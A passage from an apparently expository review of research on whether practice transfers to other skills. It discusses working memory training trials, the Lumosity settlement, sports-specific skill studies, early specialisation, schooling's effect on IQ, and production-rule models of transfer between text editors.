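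The German trial had a very different result. In *The Impact of Working Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, Berger, Fehr and colleagues assigned whole classes of six- and seven-year-olds to either five weeks of computerised memory training or normal teaching. The trained children improved in working memory, and later in geometry, reading, fluid intelligence and the ability to resist impulses. These wider benefits grew over time and were clearest after about a year. Three years after the training, they were about 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school than the children who had normal teaching.

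*Training spatial cognition enhances mathematical learning in a randomized study of 17,000 children* (Judd and Klingberg, 2021) describes a trial in Sweden that used an app with children aged six to eight. All the children practised mathematics for seven weeks, and the app randomly assigned them different amounts of other exercises. Children who did more visual working memory or reasoning exercises improved more in mathematics than those who spent that time rotating shapes.

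| Study | Age | Children | Training | Comparison | Academic result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues | 6–7 | Weakest working memory | Memory games | Usual lessons | No benefit after two years |
| Jerrim and colleagues | 9–10 | Whole year groups | Chess | Usual lessons | No benefit after one year |
| Berger and colleagues | 6–7 | Whole classes | Memory games | Usual lessons | Benefits after one to three years |
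| Judd and Klingberg | 6–8 | Users of a mathematics app | Memory or reasoning, plus mathematics | Other spatial exercises, plus mathematics | Small benefit within the app |

The English children were older, which might explain why chess had no effect, but age can't explain why the Australian and German trials had different results. The children in those two trials were the same age, did similar training and had similar comparison groups. One difference is that the Australian children all had weak working memory, and such children may be less able to turn a small gain into better learning. Another is that the German children trained together as a class, so none of them missed lessons that their classmates had.

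The German result is also harder to interpret because whole classes trained together. Teachers knew which classes had trained and might have taught them differently or expected more of them. Teachers and parents also help decide which secondary school a German child attends, so the academic-track result could partly reflect their expectations. And because children in the same class share a teacher, the trial's 572 children in 31 classes provide less information than 572 children assigned individually would. If a tenth of the variation in scores lay between classes, they would provide about as much information as 210 children assigned individually.

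Berger and colleagues propose that the benefits grew because children with better working memory and self-control learn more at school each day. This is a sensible theory, and a test straight after training would miss such an effect. But Roberts and colleagues waited two years and found none. An effect this large on secondary schooling, from a few weeks of memory games, needs to be confirmed in another trial with many more classes before schools rely on it.

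The Swedish study has the best control for expectation, because all the children used the same app and did some kind of mental exercise. The children also practised mathematics directly, so the study tested whether memory exercises helped them learn something they were already practising, which is easier than improving schoolwork through memory exercises alone. The mathematics tests were part of the app, and the study did not follow the children's later results at school. With so many children, it could detect differences of less than 0.05 standard deviations, so a statistically significant effect could be too small to be useful. Klingberg helped to create Cogmed, the programme that failed in the Australian trial.

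### The Lumosity settlement

Companies sold brain training without waiting for results from trials like these. Lumos Labs, which makes the Lumosity games, advertised that playing for 10 to 15 minutes a few times a week would help people do better at work and school and would delay memory loss and dementia in old age. In January 2016, the US Federal Trade Commission charged that the company lacked adequate scientific evidence for these claims. Lumos Labs agreed to pay $2 million to settle the case. The settlement also required it to have reliable scientific evidence before making such claims again.

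## Experiments and career records in sport

Franklin Henry, who studied motor skills at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in the 1950s and 1960s that there is no general athletic ability that practice at any sport might strengthen, even though some people seem to be good at every sport they try. According to his specificity hypothesis, each motor skill depends on its own set of abilities, so a person's performance at one skill barely helps predict their performance at another.

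His evidence was a series of weak correlations. In 1930, Seashore tested 50 adults on eight fine motor skills and found an average correlation of 0.25 (Hands, McIntyre and Parker, 2018, *The General Motor Ability Hypothesis*). At that level, one skill accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in another. In 1961, Henry found almost no correlation between how quickly people reacted and how fast they then moved. Other researchers found similarly weak correlations when they compared tests of balance or strength.

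Hands and colleagues think the field gave up on general motor ability too soon. Correlations look weaker when tests are unreliable or when the people tested are all about equally skilled. Even if every pair of Seashore's eight tests had correlated at only 0.25, a single component could have accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in the scores. Larkin and colleagues gave ten varied motor tasks to 1,619 ten-year-olds and reported one underlying factor that accounted for 45 per cent of the variation, but they used a two-stage analysis, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

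Even a strong general factor would not show that practice transfers, for the same reason that correlations between mental tests do not. Experiments that change the conditions after practice are more informative. Keetch (2009), in *Especial Skills*, describes one by Proteau and colleagues, in which people practised aiming at a target by hand for either 200 or 2,000 trials. Some could see both their arm and the target, and others could see only the target. Everyone then took a test without seeing their arm. Those who had practised with a full view did much worse than those who had not. Losing sight of the arm also did more harm after 2,000 trials than after 200, so more practice had made the skill more dependent on the conditions of practice.

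### The basketball free throw

A free throw is an unopposed shot from a line 15 feet (4.6 metres) from the basket. Players usually take it as a set shot, with both feet on the floor. They rarely use the set shot anywhere else because a defender can easily block it. Experienced players have therefore taken many thousands of set shots from one distance and few from any other. Keetch, Schmidt, Lee and Young used this imbalance in experiments published in 2005.

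Shots get harder with distance, so the researchers had to estimate how well a player would shoot from 15 feet without any special advantage there. They had players shoot from several distances between 9 and 21 feet, then fitted a straight line to each player's results at every distance except 15 feet. For example, a player might make 84, 80 and 76 per cent of shots from 9, 11 and 13 feet, and 68, 64 and 60 per cent from 17, 19 and 21 feet. The line falls by 2 percentage points per foot and predicts 72 per cent at 15 feet. If the player makes 81 per cent from there, the extra 9 points are specific to that distance.

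The table gives average results. The men's figures are the percentage of shots scored. The others are percentages of the maximum score on a scale that also gave points for clean shots and near misses.

| Players and shot | Predicted at 15 feet | Actual at 15 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Eight college men, set shot | 72.0 | 80.8 |
| Eight college women, set shot | 68.4 | 74.9 |
| Same women, set shot, court lines covered | 66.9 | 76.7 |
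| Same women, jump shot | 74.5 | 75.4 |
| Same women, jump shot, court lines covered | 73.2 | 74.2 |
| Nine novices, set shot | 28.0 | 28.8 |

The skilled players had an advantage at the free-throw line only with the shot they normally practised there. They had no such advantage with jump shots, which players practise from all over the court. Covering the lines on the floor made no difference, so the players were not relying on them.

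A later experiment tested whether the players had learned only how hard to throw a ball 15 feet. If so, they should have done equally well from any angle at that distance, but they did better from the free-throw line than from equally distant spots to the left and right. Keetch concluded that the skill depended partly on the familiar view of the basket from straight ahead.

Keetch also suggests that years of free throws had given the players little or no advantage at other distances, but the experiments can't show this because they didn't include similar players who had never practised free throws. The skilled women's predicted score at 15 feet was 40 points higher than the novices', while their extra advantage there was only 7 to 10 points. Most of their superiority was therefore not specific to the free-throw line, though some of it may have come from other basketball practice or from better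 shooters being more likely to make a college team.

### General training for perception and attention

Several companies sell on-screen training for attention or eyesight, based on the idea that it will help athletes play better. Fransen (2024) argues in *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* that nobody has shown this. Fransen, who advises sporting organisations on such products, relies partly on the pooled trials of memory training, in which people improved on memory tests but hardly at all on anything else.

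*A Systematic Review of Commercial Cognitive Training Devices* (Harris, Wilson and Vine, 2018) found 43 trials in adults, covering seven products. Only one trial tested a sporting skill. Researchers with known ties to the companies ran 18 of the trials, and only eight trials checked whether gains lasted. Harris and colleagues attribute the lack of evidence mainly to missing and poorly designed studies, rather than to trials that convincingly showed no benefit. Some of the products may still work, but this evidence gives a club no reason to buy one.

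Only one trial included a sporting test. It used NeuroTracker, in which a person watches identical balls move in a three-dimensional display and tries to track a few that were marked at the start. Romeas and colleagues (2016) gave this training to nine university footballers, while seven others watched football videos. A coach then rated the players' decisions in small-sided matches. The trained players' passing decisions improved more than the other group's, but their dribbling and shooting decisions did not.

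With groups of nine and seven, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more. Testing three outcomes also raised the chance of at least one false positive to about 14 per cent. Romeas and colleagues combined the video group with players who had done no extra training, which weakened their control for expectation. Fransen thinks it is premature to treat the result as evidence of transfer to the field.

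Later work has not strengthened the case for transfer much. Weng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual, visuomotor, and kinesthetic abilities in football players*, conclude that object-tracking practice reliably improves tracking but does not dependably improve passing decisions. In one six-week trial they describe, amateur footballers who did agility training that also required decisions got better at agility and at dribbling under mental load, but adding object tracking brought no further benefit.

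Stroboscopic glasses have a similar record. They repeatedly block the wearer's view for a moment, which in theory teaches athletes to pick up information faster, even after they take the glasses off. Fransen cites studies in which people who trained with them improved on laboratory tests of motion sensitivity, short-term memory and timing. Results in ice hockey and in one badminton study were inconclusive, another badminton study found no benefit, and a four-week programme did not improve footballers' dribbling. In a more recent eight-week trial that Weng and colleagues include, footballers who trained with the glasses got better at anticipation than the controls. Both groups improved at tracking and decision-making, and the researchers did not test anyone on the pitch.

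Proteau's experiment suggests one reason practice with glasses that interrupt vision might not help much. People who practised without seeing their arm became good at performing without seeing it. Athletes who practise with the glasses may likewise become good at playing with interrupted vision.

Some evidence suggests that general training can improve performance in sport. Harris and colleagues mention an experiment in which recreational tennis players volleyed better under pressure after practising a computer task that required them to ignore distractions. A preregistered trial with college baseball players reported that training dynamic vision, the ability to see moving objects clearly, improved their hitting in batting practice. But Fransen points out that many participants dropped out of that trial, and that players from different universities had played different amounts of baseball.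 Transfer from general training to sport remains possible, but other researchers need to repeat both results.

Training that improves athletes' scores on a laboratory test may not improve their play, even if the gain is real. Weng and colleagues cite a study in which college footballers' speed at responding to lights did not predict how quickly they changed direction in a field test. In another study, laboratory scores for anticipation and decision-making did not predict skilled footballers' performance on the field.

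### Training with the sport's own cues

Other programmes train athletes on scenes from their own sport. In a common method called temporal occlusion, a video of an opponent stops just before or after the opponent strikes or releases the ball, and the athlete watching has to predict where the ball will go. Stopping the video earlier forces the athlete to rely on cues such as the opponent's posture.

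*Effects of Perceptual-Cognitive Training on Anticipation and Decision-Making Skills in Team Sports* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) pooled 22 studies of athletes with more than three years' experience. Most of the studies used videos or simulations of the athletes' own sport for training, though three used generic object tracking. In laboratory tests, trained athletes made more accurate decisions than controls by 1.51 standard deviations. On the field or court, the advantage was 0.65 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 1.16). They also responded faster than controls, by 0.91 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.44 in the field.

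Part of this gap may arise because tests in play are noisier than video tests. A player makes only a few relevant decisions in play, and the success of each also depends on teammates and opponents. Noise widens the spread of scores, so the same real improvement amounts to fewer standard deviations. But noise would explain the whole gap in accuracy only if field scores were more than twice as spread out as laboratory scores. It is at least as likely that athletes learned something about responding to videos that did not help them elsewhere.

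"On the field" also covers very different tests. The table sorts the 22 studies by the test closest to real play.

| Closest test to real play | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test only | 5 | Handball players responding to video |
| Sprint in response to a cue | 3 | Footballers running left or right |
| Single sporting action | 7 | Blocking a volleyball attack |
| Small-sided or practice game | 5 | Four-a-side basketball |
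| Actual competition | 2 | Basketball and Australian football |

Seventeen of the studies measured something outside the laboratory, but only two measured decisions in actual competition, and Zhu and colleagues could not extract usable figures from one of those. The 13 studies behind the average of 0.65 had 247 participants between them, or about 19 each. With trials this small, publication bias has probably inflated the average. Even so, this is better evidence of a benefit during play than anyone has produced for general brain training.

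Zhu and colleagues recommend virtual reality because studies that used it or other three-dimensional displays had the largest effect in field tests, at 0.96, compared with 0.46 for life-size video and 0.19 for video on a computer screen. But these differences could easily be due to chance (*p* = .449). And three of the six three-dimensional studies with a field test used generic object tracking, with no players or pitch in view. The comparison therefore can't show that realistic scenes made the training work.

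Gray's 2017 randomised trial of 80 high-school baseball players provides better evidence for virtual reality. For six weeks, one group of 20 did two 45-minute sessions a week of virtual batting that adapted to each player's performance. A second group did virtual batting that did not adapt, a third did extra real batting practice, and a fourth did only its normal training. The adaptive group improved more than the others on most measures, including tests of real batting. Its players also had better league statistics the following season and reached higher levels of competition over the next five years.

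Few training studies follow athletes into competition like this. Adaptive virtual practice helped more than real batting practice, which complicates the idea that practice should resemble the game as closely as possible. A simulator can keep giving players the pitches they find difficult, which a practice pitcher might not manage. With 20 players per group, however, a few talented individuals could have strongly influenced the five-year results.

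Practising with a sport's own cues does not seem to improve general mental abilities. Heilmann, Knöbel and Lautenbach (2024), in *Improvements in executive functions by domain-specific cognitive training*, studied 31 academy footballers aged 13 to 15. Thirteen spent eight weeks doing twice-weekly football drills designed to exercise working memory, impulse control and mental flexibility, while the other 18 practised technical skills. The drills brought no advantage on computer tests of those abilities. On a 3-back test, for example, the drill group's accuracy score stayed at 38 per cent, while the other group's rose from 35 to 43, a difference that could be due to chance.

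The trial was small, and Heilmann and colleagues did not assign players at random, since all those at sports boarding schools went into the drill group. They also did not measure how well anyone played football. The drills could have improved the players' decisions in matches without affecting how they responded to letters and arrows on a screen.

Even training within the same sport can fail to transfer when the situation changes. Weng and colleagues describe a programme that taught footballers where to look before taking a penalty. It made their penalties more accurate than those of a placebo group, but the advantage disappeared in a shoot-out, when the players were more anxious. The ball, goal and action were the same, so even a close match between tasks does not guarantee transfer if people practise only when they are calm.

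### Transfer between limbs, variations and related sports

Practice with one arm or leg often helps the other. In 2017, Manca and colleagues pooled 31 studies of one-limb strength training and estimated that the untrained limb became about 12 per cent stronger. Its muscles had done little or no work, so the gain probably came mostly from changes in how the nervous system controls movement. Skills can also carry over. Weng and colleagues report a trial in which amateur footballers practised responding to visual signals for five sessions, and their faster responses carried over partly to the untrained limb. This is near transfer, because the task stays the same.

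Practising several versions of a task can also help people with versions they have not tried. Keetch describes an experiment in which Shea and Kohl taught people to squeeze a handle with a force of 175 newtons. One group practised only that force. Another practised it along with forces 25 or 50 newtons higher and lower. A third practised only 175 newtons, but for as many trials as the varied group in total. The varied group later produced 175 newtons most accurately, although the third group had practised that force more often. In other experiments, varied practice also helped people with new versions of a movement, both within the range they had practised and outside it.

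This result conflicts with a strict version of the specificity hypothesis, which predicts that people who practise only the tested force will do best. Schmidt's 1975 schema theory offers an explanation, which is that people learn a rule relating effort to outcome, and varied examples make the rule more accurate. But the theory doesn't predict the special advantage at the free-throw line, because every set shot should improve the same rule.

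Varied practice probably teaches a relationship that applies to a family of similar movements, and thousands of repetitions of one movement probably add learning specific to that movement. The laboratory experiments involved simple movements and fairly little practice, so they don't show how a basketball player should divide ten years of training.

Some skills also carry over between sports that have a similar structure. In 2004, Smeeton, Ward and Williams showed skilled football, field hockey and volleyball players clips from all three sports, then tested how well they recognised clips they had already seen. The football and hockey players recognised structured play in each other's sports faster than the volleyball players did. Football and hockey both involve two teams moving through the same space towards opposite goals, whereas a net separates volleyball teams. But the researchers did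 not assign players to sports, and they tested recognition rather than playing ability.

### Early specialisation and later success

If related sports share skills, children who play several might eventually overtake those who specialise early. Güllich, Macnamara and Hambrick (2021), in *What Makes a Champion?*, pooled 51 studies covering 6,096 athletes, including 772 of the world's best. They found that world-class adults had practised other sports more in childhood and adolescence than athletes who reached only national level. The world-class athletes had also started their main sport later, practised it less and progressed more slowly at first.

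The most successful junior athletes, by contrast, had started their main sport earlier, practised it more and spent less time on other sports than their less successful peers. Concentrating on one sport is therefore associated with early success, but not with reaching the very top as an adult. Informal play led by children had little association with either.

In 2025, Güllich, Barth and colleagues extended the comparison to scientists, musicians and chess players in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*. They reported similar patterns across these fields, and found that nearly 90 per cent of top performers in youth and top performers in adulthood were different people. Early success can still be a good sign despite this turnover. For example, if one in a thousand juniors eventually competes internationally, and one in ten of the best juniors does,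 the best juniors are a hundred times as likely as the average junior to do so.

Güllich and colleagues offer three explanations for the link between varied early practice and adult success. Learning several activities may make people better at learning later on. Trying several may help them find the one that suits them best. Avoiding early specialisation may reduce the risk of injury or burnout. Only the first explanation is transfer. A child who tries tennis, swimming and rowing and finds that rowing suits them best has benefited from variety, even if tennis and swimming did not improve their rowing.

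Selection could also produce the pattern. Imagine two 14-year-old rowers who both score 40 on some measure of performance. One has practised rowing for 4,000 hours, improving by 10 points per thousand hours. The other has practised for 2,000 hours, improving by 20 points per thousand, and has spent the rest of the time on other sports. A national programme accepts both, and each trains for another 6,000 hours, improving at the same rate as before. The first reaches 100 and the second 160. The better adult rower has practised rowing less and has more experience of other sports, but the other sports contributed nothing. The second rower learned faster, and so needed less practice to get into the programme.

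Researchers can't use career records to distinguish this from a real benefit of variety, because they rarely know how fast the athletes would have learned with a different childhood. Many of the records also rely on adults' memories of how much they practised as children. Comparisons of world-class with national-class athletes leave out everyone who never reached either level, so they don't show what would be best for an average child.

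Randomly assigning children to one sport or several would remove the selection problem, but such a trial is hardly feasible for studying world-class success. If one child in 10,000 became a world-class athlete, a trial with 100,000 children in each group would produce only about ten per group. Researchers could more realistically measure how quickly the children learn a new sport a few years later. That would directly test the first of Güllich and colleagues' explanations.

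## Schooling and the teaching of general principles

A year of school gives a child several hundred hours of practice in many subjects, far more than any trial of brain training has offered. People who stay in education longer score higher on intelligence tests, but more able pupils also tend to stay longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 28 studies that tried to separate these two effects, with more than 600,000 participants in total. They concluded that each extra year raises scores by roughly 1 to 5 IQ points, and called education "the most consistent, robust, and durable method" yet found for raising intelligence.

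### What a year of school adds to IQ scores

Some of the studies use the cutoff date for starting school. If a school admits children who turn six by 31 August, a child born on that day starts a year earlier than a child born the day after. Researchers test pupils in neighbouring school years, work out how scores rise with age within each year, and measure the jump at the cutoff. Suppose the youngest pupils in the upper year score 6 points more than the oldest in the lower year. They are almost the same age, so the extra year of school must account for nearly all of the difference. Cahan and Cohen used this method with more than 12,000 Israeli children in 1989 and found that schooling improved scores on all twelve tests. A year of school had about twice the effect of a year of age.

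Other studies use changes in the law to estimate how schooling affects IQ. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and different areas made the change at different times. Brinch and Galloway compared the IQ scores of men from these areas when they were called up for military service at about 19. Many pupils would have stayed in school anyway, so the reform raised average schooling by less than two years. To account for this, the researchers divided the gain in average IQ by the gain in average schooling. They estimated that each extra year of schooling raised IQ by 3.7 points.

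The remaining studies compare adults who had the same test score when they were young but then spent different lengths of time in education.

| Method | Average age at final test | IQ points per extra year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-entry cutoff | 10 | 5.2 | 4.2 to 6.3 |
| Change in the law | 48 | 2.1 | 0.9 to 3.2 |
| Same earlier score | 63 | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.6 |

The cutoff studies gave the largest estimate, but they tested children who were still at school. Nearly half of their results came from tests of reading, arithmetic and other school subjects. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests, compared with 3.8 on the others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no cutoff study that followed the children into adulthood, so nobody knows how much of the gain lasts.

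Comparing people with the same earlier score has a different problem. No test is perfectly accurate, and the test often underestimated the ability of people who stay in education longer than their childhood score would predict. Suppose a fifth of the variation in scores on both tests is noise, true ability never changes, and true ability correlates at 0.5 with years of education, which have a standard deviation of two years. Even if schooling did nothing, this method would show a gain of about 0.8 IQ points per year of education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* raises this objection to the estimate for higher education, and reports a smaller effect after correcting for test error.

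Changes in schooling laws provide the best evidence of a lasting effect, because pupils did not choose when their area changed its rules and the estimated gain was no smaller at age 71 than at 18. Correcting for publication bias lowered the estimate from 2.1 IQ points to 1.4. On tests of reasoning, memory and mental speed, the uncorrected gain was 2.3 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations. However, these studies mostly show the effect on people who would otherwise have left school as soon as they could.

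A gain of 0.15 is larger than the average far transfer of 0.03 from working memory training in trials with active controls. But the alternative to school was usually a job, so the schooling studies had nothing like an active control group. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that school may demand more memory and reasoning than work does, and may also teach better strategies and test-taking skills. Schooling also takes far more time than working memory training, although younger adults in the COGITO study made a similar gain in reasoning after a hundred hours of practice. Researchers measured that gain soon after the practice, whereas the law-change studies measured gains decades after schooling.

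### General ability or particular skills

An IQ score combines several tests, so it can rise even if general ability does not. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not determine whether schooling had raised general ability, because most of the studies they pooled reported results for individual tests. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) examined this question in 1,091 Scottish people born in 1936. The participants took ten tests at about age 70, and most had taken an intelligence test at age 11.

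Ritchie and colleagues compared three versions of the factor model. In the first, schooling raises only the general factor, so each test score rises in proportion to its loading on that factor. In the second, schooling also raises some scores directly. In the third, it raises particular scores without changing the general factor. The third version fitted the data best, with direct links from schooling to seven of the ten tests. In one check, its advantage over the second version was slight (*p* = .04).

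The better fit does not by itself show that schooling did not affect the general factor, because a rise in that factor, with the right changes in the specific parts, would produce the same scores. The three tests without a link to schooling are more informative. They required people to repeat digits backwards, put letters and numbers in order, and remember a sequence of positions, all of which use working memory. If schooling had raised the general factor, it should have raised these scores too.

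A rough calculation from the published correlations suggests that, among people with the same test score at age 11, an extra 1.1 years of schooling was associated with scores 0.16 standard deviations higher on story recall and 0.14 higher on matrix reasoning, but only 0.04 higher on backward digits and 0.03 higher on positions. Inaccuracy in the childhood test may have inflated all the figures. But it would tend to make schooling appear to raise general ability, so it can't easily explain why the associations with the working memory tests were so small.

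The link with matrix reasoning matters because the 2008 working memory experiments used matrix tests to measure fluid intelligence. Schools don't usually teach matrix puzzles, so schooling may well improve skills that teachers don't set out to teach, even if it does not improve every ability. Ritchie and colleagues also cite a study in which better schools raised pupils' scores in mathematics and English but not in processing speed, working memory or reasoning. These comparisons are observational, and the Scottish participants were 70 when they took the later tests, so an earlier effect on general ability could have faded.

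### Teaching a principle

Schools also teach principles that apply to many problems, and a pupil who understands one may be able to use it in a new situation. *Refraction of light in water* (Glessmer, 2016) describes how Charles Judd tested this in 1908 by having children throw darts at an underwater target. Half of the children also learned how light bends as it enters water. Both groups did equally well at the depth where they practised. When Judd changed the depth, the children who had learned about refraction did much better.

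When someone looks down at 45 degrees, a target under 30 centimetres of water is about 11 centimetres nearer than it appears, but a target under 10 centimetres is only about 4 centimetres nearer. A child who has learned to aim 11 centimetres short of where the target appears will miss by about 7 centimetres in the shallower water, while a child who understands refraction knows to correct less.

In *Rethinking Transfer*, Bransford and Schwartz cite Judd's work as evidence for learning with understanding. The transfer Judd found was still near transfer, since the children threw the same darts at the same kind of target. Thorndike and Woodworth could also have counted the principle as an identical element, but their theory gave teachers no reason to expect a physics lesson to improve children's dart throwing.

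Judd's children did not have to work out that refraction was relevant. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, tested whether people notice that an idea applies to a problem from a very different field. They used the radiation problem, in which a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays harm neither. The best answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once.

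Before trying the problem, some students memorised a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined, and a large force would set off the mines, so the general divides the army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. Some students then received a hint that a story they had read might help. The table combines three of Gick and Holyoak's experiments and counts partial as well as complete solutions.

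| Preparation | Hint | Students who found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | No | 4 of 50 |
| Fortress story and two irrelevant ones | Yes | 11 of 12 |
| Fortress story and two irrelevant ones | No | 3 of 15 |
| Fortress story only | No | 7 of 17 |
| Same 17 students, after a second attempt | Yes | 13 of 17 |

Students who had memorised three stories remembered the fortress story equally well with or without the hint, so forgetting does not explain the difference. Twelve of the 15 who were not given the hint said it had not occurred to them to use the stories. They had the knowledge they needed and could apply it, but did not recognise that it was relevant, and outside a laboratory there is rarely anyone to point this out.

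The groups were small, but the hint's effect was too large to plausibly be due to chance. Bransford and Schwartz cite later work by the same researchers to show that meeting an idea in several contexts makes people more likely to transfer it.

People can also transfer a bad idea. In another experiment, Gick and Holyoak asked 45 students to solve the general's problem themselves. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, 10 then suggested spreading the radiation treatment over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. Spreading out the treatment would not work, because the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally.

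In 1986, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett had more success teaching a principle that applies to many everyday judgments. The law of large numbers implies that a small sample is more likely to mislead than a large one. For example, a baseball player's brilliant first season may owe a lot to luck, so the second will probably be worse. Brief training in this law improved people's reasoning about everyday problems, and training with examples from one kind of problem helped about as much with other kinds. The researchers also telephoned students on a statistics course for a supposed survey about sport. Students near the end of the course gave more statistical answers to some of the questions than those who had just begun.

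This transfer is broader than most of the transfer in brain-training trials, because the students applied what they had learned at home, in conversation, to a subject outside the course. But the training improved their use of one set of rules and may not have improved their reasoning in general. Fong and Nisbett later found that after two weeks, trained people used the law of large numbers more readily on the kind of problem they had practiced than on another kind. They still did better than untrained people on both.

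Similarly, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett found that postgraduate students of psychology and medicine became better at statistical reasoning over two years, while those of law and chemistry did not improve much. The students had chosen their subjects, so existing differences between them may have contributed to this result. Still, the students who improved were the ones whose courses gave them practice in drawing conclusions from uncertain evidence.

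### Learning to program

Many schools now teach programming partly in the hope that it will help pupils think. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2018) pooled 105 studies with 9,139 participants, who had an average of 25 hours of lessons. Learning to program improved programming skills by 0.75 standard deviations and other skills by 0.47.

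| Skill tested | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Creative thinking | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | 0.57 |
| Monitoring one's own thinking | 0.44 |
| Reasoning | 0.37 |
| Spatial skills | 0.37 |
| Other school subjects | 0.28 |
| Literacy | −0.02 |

*The transfer effects of computational thinking*, another meta-analysis, also reports a positive effect on subjects beyond computer science. An effect of 0.47 is about four times the uncorrected 0.12 for working memory training. Programming may well transfer more, because it involves breaking a problem into parts, testing a solution and finding mistakes, which are also useful in mathematics. But some of the skills that Scherer and colleagues count as far transfer are very close to what the pupils practised. In several studies, children wrote programs in Logo, a language often used to draw shapes, and then took geometry tests. The absence of any effect on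 literacy fits this explanation.

The choice of control group has an even larger effect on the result. The far-transfer effect was 0.64 against untreated controls, who mostly had their usual lessons, and 0.15 against treated controls, who received another kind of training in the skill that the researchers later tested. If pupils who learn to program do as well on a reasoning test as pupils who take a course in reasoning, programming may have helped a good deal. The 0.15 figure therefore probably understates the benefit of programming, while the 0.64 figure probably includes the effects of novelty and expectation.

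Scherer and colleagues also accepted weaker studies than Sala, Aksayli and colleagues did in their 2019 analysis of brain training. Some had no pretest, and some assigned whole classes instead of individuals. Stricter rules for including studies helped to reduce the estimate for chess, and might do the same for programming. Ten results were implausibly large, at 2.1 to 8.6 standard deviations, and without them the far-transfer estimate falls to 0.39. Among the remaining results for all skills, the average effect was 0.33 on standardised tests and 0.49 on other tests, perhaps because researchers and teachers wrote tests that resembled their lessons.

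Programming lessons probably help with some related skills, particularly in mathematics. It is much less certain whether they improve reasoning more than an equally engaging course would.

### Transfer as faster later learning

Nearly all of these experiments measure transfer by giving people a new problem and recording how well they do without help. Bransford and Schwartz call this sequestered problem solving, because the participants, like a sequestered jury, have no access to outside information. They argue that it misses much of what education is for. Employers, for example, expect new recruits to learn the job, not to know everything about it already. Bransford and Schwartz would also measure preparation for future learning, meaning how quickly or well people learn something new when they have books, teachers or feedback.

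In one of their examples, fifth-graders and college students both wrote poor plans to save bald eagles from extinction. But when the researchers asked what they would want to find out, the fifth-graders mostly asked about individual eagles, such as what they eat, while the college students asked about ecosystems and predators. Better questions should help people learn, but the researchers did not measure whether the college students learned faster. College students are also older than fifth-graders, and colleges select them partly for their ability.

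A second experiment provides stronger evidence. Schwartz and Bransford taught college students about memory in three ways, then asked them to predict the results of a new memory experiment. One group summarised a textbook chapter and heard a lecture. Another looked for patterns in data from classic experiments and heard the same lecture. The last group worked through the data twice but heard no lecture. The group that studied the data and heard the lecture made much better predictions than the other two. Studying the data had prepared these students to learn from the lecture, though it would have seemed almost useless if they had been tested without hearing the lecture.

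That result supports the objection to standard tests, but it is not evidence of far transfer, because the data, the lecture and the final test all concerned memory experiments. Singley and Anderson's research on text editors, which Bransford and Schwartz also cite, has the same limitation. People who already knew one editor benefited much more from that knowledge on their second day with a new one than on their first, but the two programs had a lot in common.

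To find out whether brain training has hidden benefits of this kind, researchers could randomly assign people to the training or to an active control, then teach everyone the same unfamiliar subject and test them after each lesson. The timing of the tests would matter. Suppose scores after $t$ lessons follow

$$P(t) = 80 - 60e^{-kt}$$

where $k$ is the rate of learning, and that training raises $k$ from 0.2 to 0.3. Both groups score 20 before the first lesson, so a standard transfer test finds nothing. After five lessons, the trained group scores 67 and the control group 58. After 20 lessons, both are close to 80 and the difference has almost disappeared.

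The new subject would have to share little with the training, because otherwise faster learning would show only near transfer. The trial would also need about 390 people per group to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Roberts and colleagues' trial of memory training in Australian schools came close to this design by following the children through two years of ordinary lessons. It found no benefit to their schoolwork.

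## Theories and models of why practice stays narrow

To predict transfer from identical elements, researchers have to list each task's elements beforehand, which Thorndike and Woodworth did not do. In the 1980s, Singley and Anderson did this for text editing. They wrote out the steps a person follows in each of several editors, then counted the steps the editors shared.

### Production rules

Each step was a production rule, an instruction of the form "if this condition holds, do that", such as "if the next correction is further down the page, move down a line". According to *Transfer*, a chapter on training from the US National Academies, Singley and Anderson needed 107 rules to simulate work in three editors. Some rules applied to all three editors, others to only one or two. In Anderson's theory, learners begin with facts they can put into words, and practice turns these into rules they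 apply automatically. Someone who already has some of the rules for a new editor should therefore need less practice with it.

Expected transfer is the share of steps in the new task that the old rules cover, counting a rule each time it is used. Suppose each correction in a new editor takes 20 steps, and rules from the old editor cover 15 of them. Expected transfer is then 15/20, or 75 per cent. If practice on the new editor cuts the time per correction from 100 seconds to 40, someone who switches from the old editor should take 100 − 0.75 × 60 = 55 seconds. Expected transfer from the new editor to the old is only 50 per cent if the old editor takes 30 steps per correction and the shared rules again cover 15.

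Taatgen (2013), in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, describes how Singley and Anderson tested such predictions. Students from a secretarial school, who could type but had never used a text editor, made corrections for three hours a day over six days. Of the three editors in the study, ED and EDT showed one line at a time and required typed commands to change it, while Emacs showed a page of text with a movable cursor.

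Beginners took 115 seconds per correction in ED, a line editor. On the third day, people who had spent two days on EDT, another line editor, took 46 seconds in ED, while people who had used ED all along took 44. The first group was 69 seconds faster than the beginners and the second was 71 seconds faster, so transfer from EDT to ED was 69/71, or 97 per cent.

The theory also succeeded with two screen editors that differed only in whether the user gave the action or the object first. *Transfer between text editors* (1987) reports that a model based on production rules correctly predicted how long people would need to learn one editor after the other. But the rules predicted only about half of the transfer from the line editors to Emacs.

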